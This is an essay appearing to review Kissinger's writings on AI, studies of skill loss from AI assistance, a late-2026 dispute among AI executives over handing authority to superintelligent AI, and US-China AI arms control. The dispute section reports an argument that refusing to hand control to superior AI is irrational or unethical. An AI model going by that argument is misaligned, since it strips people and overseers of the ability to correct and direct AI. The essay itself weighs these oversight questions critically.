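Kissinger and his co-authors make "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?" the defining question of their chapter on strategy. People could become more like machines through brain-computer implants or genetic changes. The Washington Times (2024), which had an advance copy, reports that the chapter discusses both under the heading "Coevolution: Artificial Humans." Kissinger and his co-authors take brain-computer links seriously, but they fear that people with AI-enhanced minds would depend on a "foreign" intelligence physically as well as mentally. Breeding enhanced people might split humanity into several hereditary lines, some vastly more powerful than others. They judge extreme redesign "generally undesirable" and prefer to make machines more like us.

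An implant would probably make deference worse. A person can see that an answer on a screen came from a machine, but a suggestion that arrived through an implant might feel like her own idea. Making machines more human is risky too, since the Journal essay warned that people already imagine humanlike reasoning behind ChatGPT's prose. *Genesis* emphasizes shared values more than a friendly manner, but it also acknowledges that cultures disagree about values, so machines would have to learn different rules for each country and, ideally, for each user.

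The reviewer at the blog Bayesian Investor (2024) found the book "frustratingly abstract and vague" and could not tell whether its authors thought human extinction would be worse than the end of democracy. He also found them out of date on current AI. They wrote that machine intelligence might one day seem eerily like that of animals, a stage he thought AI had passed by about 2022, and they described the effort to tie a model's output reliably to reality as a recent concern. He suspected a long delay between writing and publication. Their hopes for brain implants suggested to him that they overrated the implants or underrated the speed of AI. Even so, he thought Kissinger's name would lead some political and military leaders to take the risks more seriously.

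It is unclear how much of *Genesis* is Kissinger's. Schmidt has said that Kissinger led the writing, but The Washington Times reports that Schmidt and Mundie finished the manuscript at Kissinger's request after he died.

### "Perverse or even negligent"

Three years earlier, critics had accused Kissinger of abandoning his own warning. *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope* (2021), Marc Rotenberg's review for Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts *The Age of AI* with the 2018 essay. Rotenberg, a lawyer who works on AI policy, admired the essay and its prediction that AI would make faster and bigger mistakes than people do. He found no such warning in the book, and instead found the claim that once AI outperforms people at a task, "failing to apply that AI … may appear increasingly as perverse or even negligent."

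The three dots replace the words "at least as an adjunct to human efforts," which The Nation printed in full. A hospital that uses AI as a second reader of scans fits the full sentence, and its doctors still read scans. The authors were also predicting how refusing to use AI would look, not recommending that people obey it. Rotenberg's most serious charge is that the book tells people to accept an AI's refusal of credit or a job interview without an explanation, and he supports it with no quotation. The Nation's reviewer nevertheless thought he was right to single out the "negligent" passage, and called his complaint "mostly true" though "not entirely accurate," since some of Kissinger's gloom survives in the book.

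The full sentence is milder than Rotenberg made it, but it still describes a real pressure on doctors. If the AI is usually right, a doctor who wrongly overrules it has much more to explain than one who wrongly follows it. As a result, an AI meant as an adjunct can become the decision-maker without anyone choosing that.

Rotenberg also complained that the book cites Immanuel Kant on the limits of human knowledge but omits his essay "What Is Enlightenment?", which has the motto "Dare to know!" and calls on people to use their own understanding. The omission is worse than he says, because the essay offers a better foundation for Kissinger's fear than the opacity of AI does. Kant complained there about people who let a book understand for them, a pastor act as their conscience and a doctor choose their diet, and he blamed laziness and cowardice. These guardians could explain themselves perfectly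 well. On Kant's account, people give up reasoning because it is tiring and a substitute is available, so they would be tempted to rely on AI even if it explained itself well. Neither Kissinger nor his co-authors made much use of this argument.

### Inevitability, and whether Kissinger changed his mind

Beneath the book's enthusiasm, Rotenberg detected technological determinism, the view that a technology will develop and spread whatever people choose. The book described AI's advance as inevitable and warned that those who resisted would only "cede the future" to braver people. Rotenberg is right about the language. The same sentence had already appeared under Kissinger's name, almost word for word, in *The Metamorphosis*, a 2019 article in The Atlantic, just after the statement that the revolution is "unstoppable."

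That article also warns of "diminished inquisitiveness" as people entrust more of the search for knowledge to AI. Kissinger and his co-authors considered requiring human involvement in work such as reading X-rays, and programming digital assistants to refuse philosophical questions. They admitted that some of them were more optimistic than others. So within a year or so of the original essay, Kissinger held both that AI would spread and that it endangered human thought. He had not asked anyone to stop AI in 2018 either. By 2023 his warnings were as strong as ever. In between, mostly his emphasis had changed, probably depending on his co-authors.

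The two beliefs are compatible if AI's arrival is inevitable but people can still choose how to use it. The three authors took roughly this position in another Journal article. According to MIT News, they called AI's advancement "inevitable" and urged people to shape it with human values. Mundie was more precise in the Marketplace interview, saying that trying to shut AI down is "a lost cause" unless every actor on the planet can be guaranteed to comply. His argument depends on how hard it is for rivals to agree, but they could still choose to do so.

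Kissinger's proposed remedy changed more. In 2018 he wanted people to supply the philosophy that AI lacked. *Genesis*, which he co-wrote, proposed letting AI manage some of the dangers of AI, which requires much of the deference he had warned against. But the book moved closer to Rotenberg's position on one point. Rotenberg had accused Kissinger and his co-authors of wanting people to adapt to machines, and by 2024 they wanted machines to adapt to people.

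### Go players after AlphaGo

The best evidence against Kissinger comes from Go, the game that first alarmed him. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a superhuman Go program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million decisions by professional players from 1950 to 2021. Decisions improved significantly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Players learned from the machine and then found ideas of their own, making more moves that nobody had played before, and these moves tended to be better than earlier novelties.

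Because a program judged the play, "better" partly means closer to what a program would play, and some of the improvement may come from memorized openings. But professionals play their matches without AI, so the gain was in what they could do alone. They also have a strong reason to study, because they lose games and income if they don't. Few people who use AI at work are tested without it in this way, so an accountant who can always consult the software may never find out what she has forgotten.

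### Students and other learners

School experiments show that AI's effect on learning depends on the kind of help it gives. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practiced mathematics with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a tutoring version that offered hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answer, and some without AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutoring version. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI. Those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as the students who had practiced without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

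Some AI tutors do better than that. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomized trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025) in which an AI tutor built on research about teaching outperformed an active-learning class. Such a class is a harder comparison than practicing alone, and the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI weakens thought whenever people use it.

The newest trials measured how people perform after AI help stops. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 308 people AI help while they learned to solve fraction problems and gave 277 others none. The AI group did better during the learning phase. Everyone then did the last three problems alone, and the AI group solved 71% of them, compared with 77% for the control group. If AI had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance only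 about 2% of the time, but the gap is small and based on only three problems. The AI group also skipped more problems, though that difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because people used the AI in different ways.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, and AI was available only in the second, at a price that the researchers varied at random. In the final phase, those who had asked for help averaged 3.42 correct items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But people chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. A more useful finding is that people's scores with AI systematically overstated what they could do afterward without it, so a teacher or employer who saw only the assisted work would overestimate their ability to work alone.

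Programmers show a similar pattern. *Brainrot* (2026) discusses an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 software engineers, most of them early in their careers, who were learning an unfamiliar programming tool. Those with AI help understood the tool less well afterward on average, but those who asked the AI for explanations learned more than those who had it write the code. *Brainrot* also describes a trial in which almost 1,000 consultants did better at data science tasks when they had AI, though that result doesn't show whether they learned any data science.

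In these studies, AI helped people learn when they had to work toward an answer, but weakened their skills when it gave them one. The ordinary chatbot and the tutoring version in the Turkish schools used the same language model, so the difference in results came from how the students could use it.

### Doctors and the loss of an existing skill

Most of these people were failing to acquire a skill, whereas Kissinger feared that people would lose one they already had. The best-known evidence for such a loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI after they had become used to it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes these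 results and the objections to them.

A drop of six percentage points could mean missed cancers, but the comparison is weak. Only 19 doctors took part, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many have adenomas, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. If the doctors had become less skilled, one might also expect them to find fewer adenomas per examination and fewer advanced growths, but neither measure fell significantly. The study justifies watching for the effect in other hospitals, but it does not establish that AI caused the drop.

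If today's experts keep their skills but their students never acquire them, a civilization loses those skills within about a generation, as the experts retire. The school and programming experiments therefore bear more directly on Kissinger's fear than their topics suggest. But they lasted weeks at most, and they tested particular skills, which people can lose while remaining willing to ask for reasons.

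### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, AI industry leaders argued publicly about how much authority people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. On this view, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes "irrational — or even unethical." The argument resembles the "negligent" passage of 2021 but omits its reference to an adjunct.

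Mills also cited Amodei's past remarks. In February, Amodei had said that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

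Rival executives objected to any such transfer. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future" and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should surrender their free will to AI and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. He wrote that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes," and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination." He said Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of adopting slogans about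 human control without changing what they were building. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with Amodei.

The named executives disagreed less than the headlines suggested, since all of them said that people should stay in charge. But *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who saw no outcome other than rule by a superintelligence, though he did not prefer it. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman were less fatalistic. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on November 30 they called for the laboratories to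 agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards before each step up. Their proposal would make little sense if the technology were as unstoppable as Kissinger and his co-authors thought in 2019.

Amodei's distinction is a better answer to the charge about free will than to Kissinger. People can keep every formal power to govern and still lose, task by task, the ability to judge the advice they rely on. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, feared something similar, that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore." Amodei and Altman both want people to supervise AI, but supervisors would need to be able to do some of the work themselves. The Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot got worse at their own work while their practice scores went up.

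## The proposals for national strategy and arms control

Kissinger ended his 2018 essay by asking the US government for a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to develop a national vision for AI. He thought the technology lacked a philosophy, and the commission would begin to supply one. Five years later he was calling for arms control between the United States and China. By then his proposals had less to do with human reason and more to do with his earlier work in government.

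### Three commissions

In August 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the annual defense authorization act and directed it to consider how the country should advance AI to meet its security and defense needs. This was not the commission Kissinger had in mind. His essay is unlikely to have prompted it, because Representative Elise Stefanik had introduced a bill for such a commission in March, before the essay appeared.

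The final report of the NSCAI, which Schmidt chaired, warned in March 2021 that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but they wanted Washington to affirm that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Kissinger had asked what AI would do to a society built on reason, whereas the commissioners asked how the United States could stay ahead of China, which it could do even if its citizens lost the habit of asking for reasons.

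In October 2023, Kissinger and Allison's *The Path to AI Arms Control* called for another commission, modeled on the NSCAI and made up of "distinguished nonpartisan former leaders" from business, Congress, the military and the intelligence agencies. The commission would propose mandatory rules. The government would track the computing power needed to train the most advanced models, and companies would have to test each new model for extreme risks before release. Kissinger and Allison also wanted every company that trains such models to set up a group to study their human and geopolitical effects. This proposal is the closest in the plan to the 2018 request, though it assigns the work to the companies.

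Later that month, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Allison had already become doubtful about regulation, predicting in *The National Insecurity of AI* (2024) that without a major catastrophe the government would probably have no more success limiting AI than it had had limiting social media companies.

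### Whether the program serves the technology companies

In a 2021 review for The American Prospect, the technology scholars Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman argued that *The Age of AI* and the NSCAI's report both serve the technology industry. They treated the book as a companion to the report, which recommended $40 billion in federal investment in AI. In their view, both works present the large companies' computing power as vital national infrastructure and offer remedies that would enrich those companies, while suggesting that the companies are too important to the country for the government to regulate them or break them up.

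Whittaker and Suchman point out that most of the book's examples of AI come from Google, which Schmidt used to run, or from companies it bought. They also describe an organization that Schmidt launched in October 2021, shortly before the book came out. He said he had modeled it on a project that Kissinger led in the 1950s with money from Nelson Rockefeller. That project pressed for a vast increase in US military spending. Whittaker and Suchman saw the new organization as repeating its method, with China in place of the Soviet Union.

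Readers of the book should know about the conflict of interest, but it does not show that the proposals are wrong. A man who would profit from federal spending on AI may still be right that the country needs it. Whittaker and Suchman also wrote that the book's picture of AI bore no resemblance to the systems companies were building. Five years of progress in AI have weakened that objection but not the one about money, because companies have more to gain as AI becomes more capable.

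Kissinger's essay with Allison is hard to fit into their account. Kissinger and Allison wrote it without Schmidt, and they warn that competing companies are "certain" to give too little weight to national interests. They also propose binding rules, which the companies had not yet had to accept. But they praise the leading companies for recognizing their responsibilities to humanity, and they reserve places for former business leaders on the commission that would draft the rules.

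### Why AI is harder to limit than missiles

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening harm that would outweigh any gain from it. It is stable only if each side believes the other could still strike back after a surprise attack, so each needs to know roughly what weapons the other has. In the Cold War, each side could count the other's missile silos and bombers in satellite photographs, so arms control treaties could set limits that both sides could check.

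In their 2019 article for The Atlantic, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher doubted that these methods would work for AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state can use AI to develop weapons and tactics in simulation, where no satellite will see them.
2. Much of their value lies in the enemy's ignorance. A missile is just as destructive after the enemy learns of it, but software that exploits a flaw in a network becomes useless once the enemy fixes the flaw.
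3. Arms control requires disclosure, so a state would lose its advantage by negotiating.
4. States will therefore keep their abilities secret. A government that cannot tell what its rival has may fear the worst and be tempted to strike first.

The three authors called the possible result "absolute insecurity." But they left out that states have a reason to disclose some of their capabilities, because a weapon can't deter an attacker who doesn't know about it.

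They also used "opacity" for two different problems, the secrecy of rivals and AI's inability to explain itself. Inspectors can overcome secrecy if a government lets them in, but they can do much less when the government itself does not know how its system will behave in a crisis. Even if the United States and China shared everything they knew about their military AI, it could still behave in ways neither expected.

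Kissinger and Allison added three more differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the bomb. AI is digital, so it can't be counted the way warheads can. And it advances too quickly for negotiations that last decades. They wanted limits in place before machines began "to set their own objectives," which some experts expected within five years. In 2018, Kissinger had claimed that AI already did this.

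Lamberth and Scharre are somewhat more hopeful in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They compared past attempts to restrict weapons and found that success was most likely when the weapon had little military value, the rule was simple, few countries had to agree and each could check on the others. The wording of a ban matters a great deal. Before the First World War, states banned only poison gas delivered by projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters. The later ban on blinding lasers forbids a purpose instead of a technical feature, and it has held so far.

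AI fits these conditions badly because it has many civilian uses and no agreed definition. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states could still check compliance through intrusive inspections, rules about externally visible features such as a drone's size or payload, or limits on computing hardware.

AI's dependence on hardware weakens Kissinger and Allison's claim that "the essence of artificial intelligence is conceptual." They themselves wrote that only the United States and China had the computing capacity to train the most advanced models. That capacity consists of physical chips, and McNamara (2024) observes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, that governments can track chips much as they track weapons-grade uranium. But counting chips shows who could train a powerful model, not how they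 use it. An inspector could count every chip in a military data center without learning whether the model there plans supply routes or picks targets. Others may also be able to copy a trained model cheaply.

### The plan for Washington and Beijing

Kissinger and Allison thought an agreement was still possible despite these difficulties. They argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had found common interests even as mortal enemies. Neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and neither wanted the other to launch one by accident or lose one to terrorists. Allison's later paper cites permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without the right codes. Once American engineers had invented them, the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had something similar.

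Under the plan, Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, would first talk privately at the November 2023 summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in San Francisco. Each would explain how he judged the risks of AI, what his government was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it was stopping its companies from exporting dangers. The two leaders would then create an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists and other experts, who could speak freely because their governments would not formally endorse them. Later, the countries with advanced AI would hold formal negotiations aimed at creating an international agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

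Kissinger and Allison rejected three more drastic ideas: Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's proposal for a global body to control it. Similar plans had failed for nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States offered to hand its bombs to a United Nations authority if every other country agreed not to build any, and the Soviet Union refused. Kissinger and Allison concluded that such plans fail because they require leading states to give up some of their sovereignty. They wrote that no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival.

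An episode from Kissinger's own career is awkward for his argument. In 1969, after a policy review that Kissinger directed as national security adviser, Nixon renounced biological weapons while the Soviet Union remained free to develop them. Kissinger could have replied that biological weapons added little to the power of a country with nuclear ones, which would agree with Lamberth and Scharre's finding about weapons of low military value. Later Soviet conduct also supports his argument, since the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but secretly built up a huge program.

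His objection to a pause is weaker. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without submitting to a higher authority, and the halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing. A pause in AI might collapse in the same way, or fail because nobody could verify it, but those objections concern trust, not sovereignty.

The proposed agency would avoid the sovereignty objection only if it did little to restrain the United States and China. The 1946 authority would have owned the world's nuclear weapons. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build a bomb, and it does not inspect the arsenals of the five recognized nuclear powers. An agency on that model could monitor countries with less advanced AI, but by Kissinger and Allison's own account, the most dangerous systems would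 come from the United States and China. If the agency inspected those systems too, it would face the objection they had raised against Marcus, as well as the 2019 objection that a country loses an advantage by disclosing it. Kissinger and Allison did not say which kind of agency they wanted.

### What the two governments have agreed

Biden and Xi did meet in November 2023 and discussed AI, though nothing suggests the essay was the reason. McNamara calls the result a "nebulous agreement" to hold more talks. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about US restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

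A more definite commitment came the following November, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The NSCAI had recommended a similar commitment in 2021. The promise required both governments to give up very little. Neither can inspect the other's command system to check that it is kept, but it is believable because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war on his behalf.

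The same month, Foreign Affairs published "War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", which Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie had adapted from *Genesis*. They wrote that AI, which lacks fear and favoritism, could make decisions about strategy more objective, but that the responsible use of force still requires human subjectivity. These claims are hard to reconcile, because commanders who consider the machine objective would face the same pressure as doctors not to overrule it, and may end up doing little more than approving its recommendations.

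Trump and Xi discussed the subject in September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due by November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House says the dialogue is about "super intelligence," the Trump administration's name for AI in general (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). However, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the leaders had finished their talks without a formal AI agreement.

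The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Either country can use the channel without revealing its abilities or admitting inspectors, which probably explains why it came before any limits. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to go further, and said in November that the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That exchange would be the nearest equivalent so far to sharing the idea of the electronic lock.

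Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should make sure AI "always remains under human control," but does not mention a military agreement or a session of the new dialogue. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

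This is a weak rule by Lamberth and Scharre's standards. It does not define a major operation, and a weapon looks the same whether or not a person approved its launch. Human involvement may also mean little if an officer has seconds to approve a target the software has chosen, since automation bias will push him to agree. The rule could still have some effect, because both governments have their own reasons to keep control of their forces.

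A global agency looks further away. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Governments at a UN conference in Geneva did agree on November 21 to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, but they left open whether the rules would be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*).

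### Asking for China's help while restricting its chips

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Beijing responded the following July by limiting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's (ASPI) The Strategist, argues that Washington was unlikely to persuade Beijing to help control dangerous AI while enforcing a policy meant to hold back China's own AI. Kissinger and Allison did not address this problem. They mentioned that China lagged in making advanced chips, but not that the United States was trying to keep it behind.

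Allison would presumably reply that rivals have done both before. The United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War, and Washington still signed arms control treaties with Moscow. Similarly, in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which still went ahead. Bessent told an interviewer that competition would not affect the military understanding.

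ASPI's objection is much stronger against the later stages of the plan. Talking, opening a hotline and promising to keep people in charge require little trust. Limits on computing power would require a great deal of it, because both governments would have to open their data centers to inspection. China would have good reason to suspect that an agency for counting chips was another way to enforce American restrictions. Even the present goodwill may not last. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new chip curbs to strain it.

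### How far the nuclear comparison holds

McNamara reports that some critics think the nuclear comparison does more harm than good because it distracts governments from devising new rules for a technology unlike any other. He does not fully agree, and thinks the history of the nuclear arms race is a useful warning. He recommends an approach from the Cold War in which one power takes a small step to reduce tension and presses the others to match it. He suggests that the European Union might go first, since it cares less about military advantage in AI and is behind in the race.

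Kissinger and Allison would accept much of what the critics say, since they thought AI differs from the bomb at least as much as it resembles it. Allison later called the differences more important, but he defended the comparison on narrower grounds. Many American strategists considered it foolish to discuss AI's dangers with China before they understood those dangers themselves. Allison answered that American and Soviet officials were just as confused about nuclear weapons when they began discussing them.

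That is a good argument for starting talks, but it gives little reason to expect them to succeed. Allison is proud that almost eight decades have passed without a war between great powers or the use of a nuclear weapon, and he credits this to "grace and good fortune" as well as to American statecraft. He also cites President John F. Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. Because the earlier approach came so close to failing, it is an uncertain guide for these talks.

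The nuclear powers also had more time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima, and the first limits on American and Soviet missiles followed two years later. Kissinger and Allison thought AI was moving too fast for such a slow process, yet their plan ends with formal negotiations and an international agency. Three years after they published it, the United States and China have a channel for reporting accidents and a promise about military decisions that only one of them has described in public.
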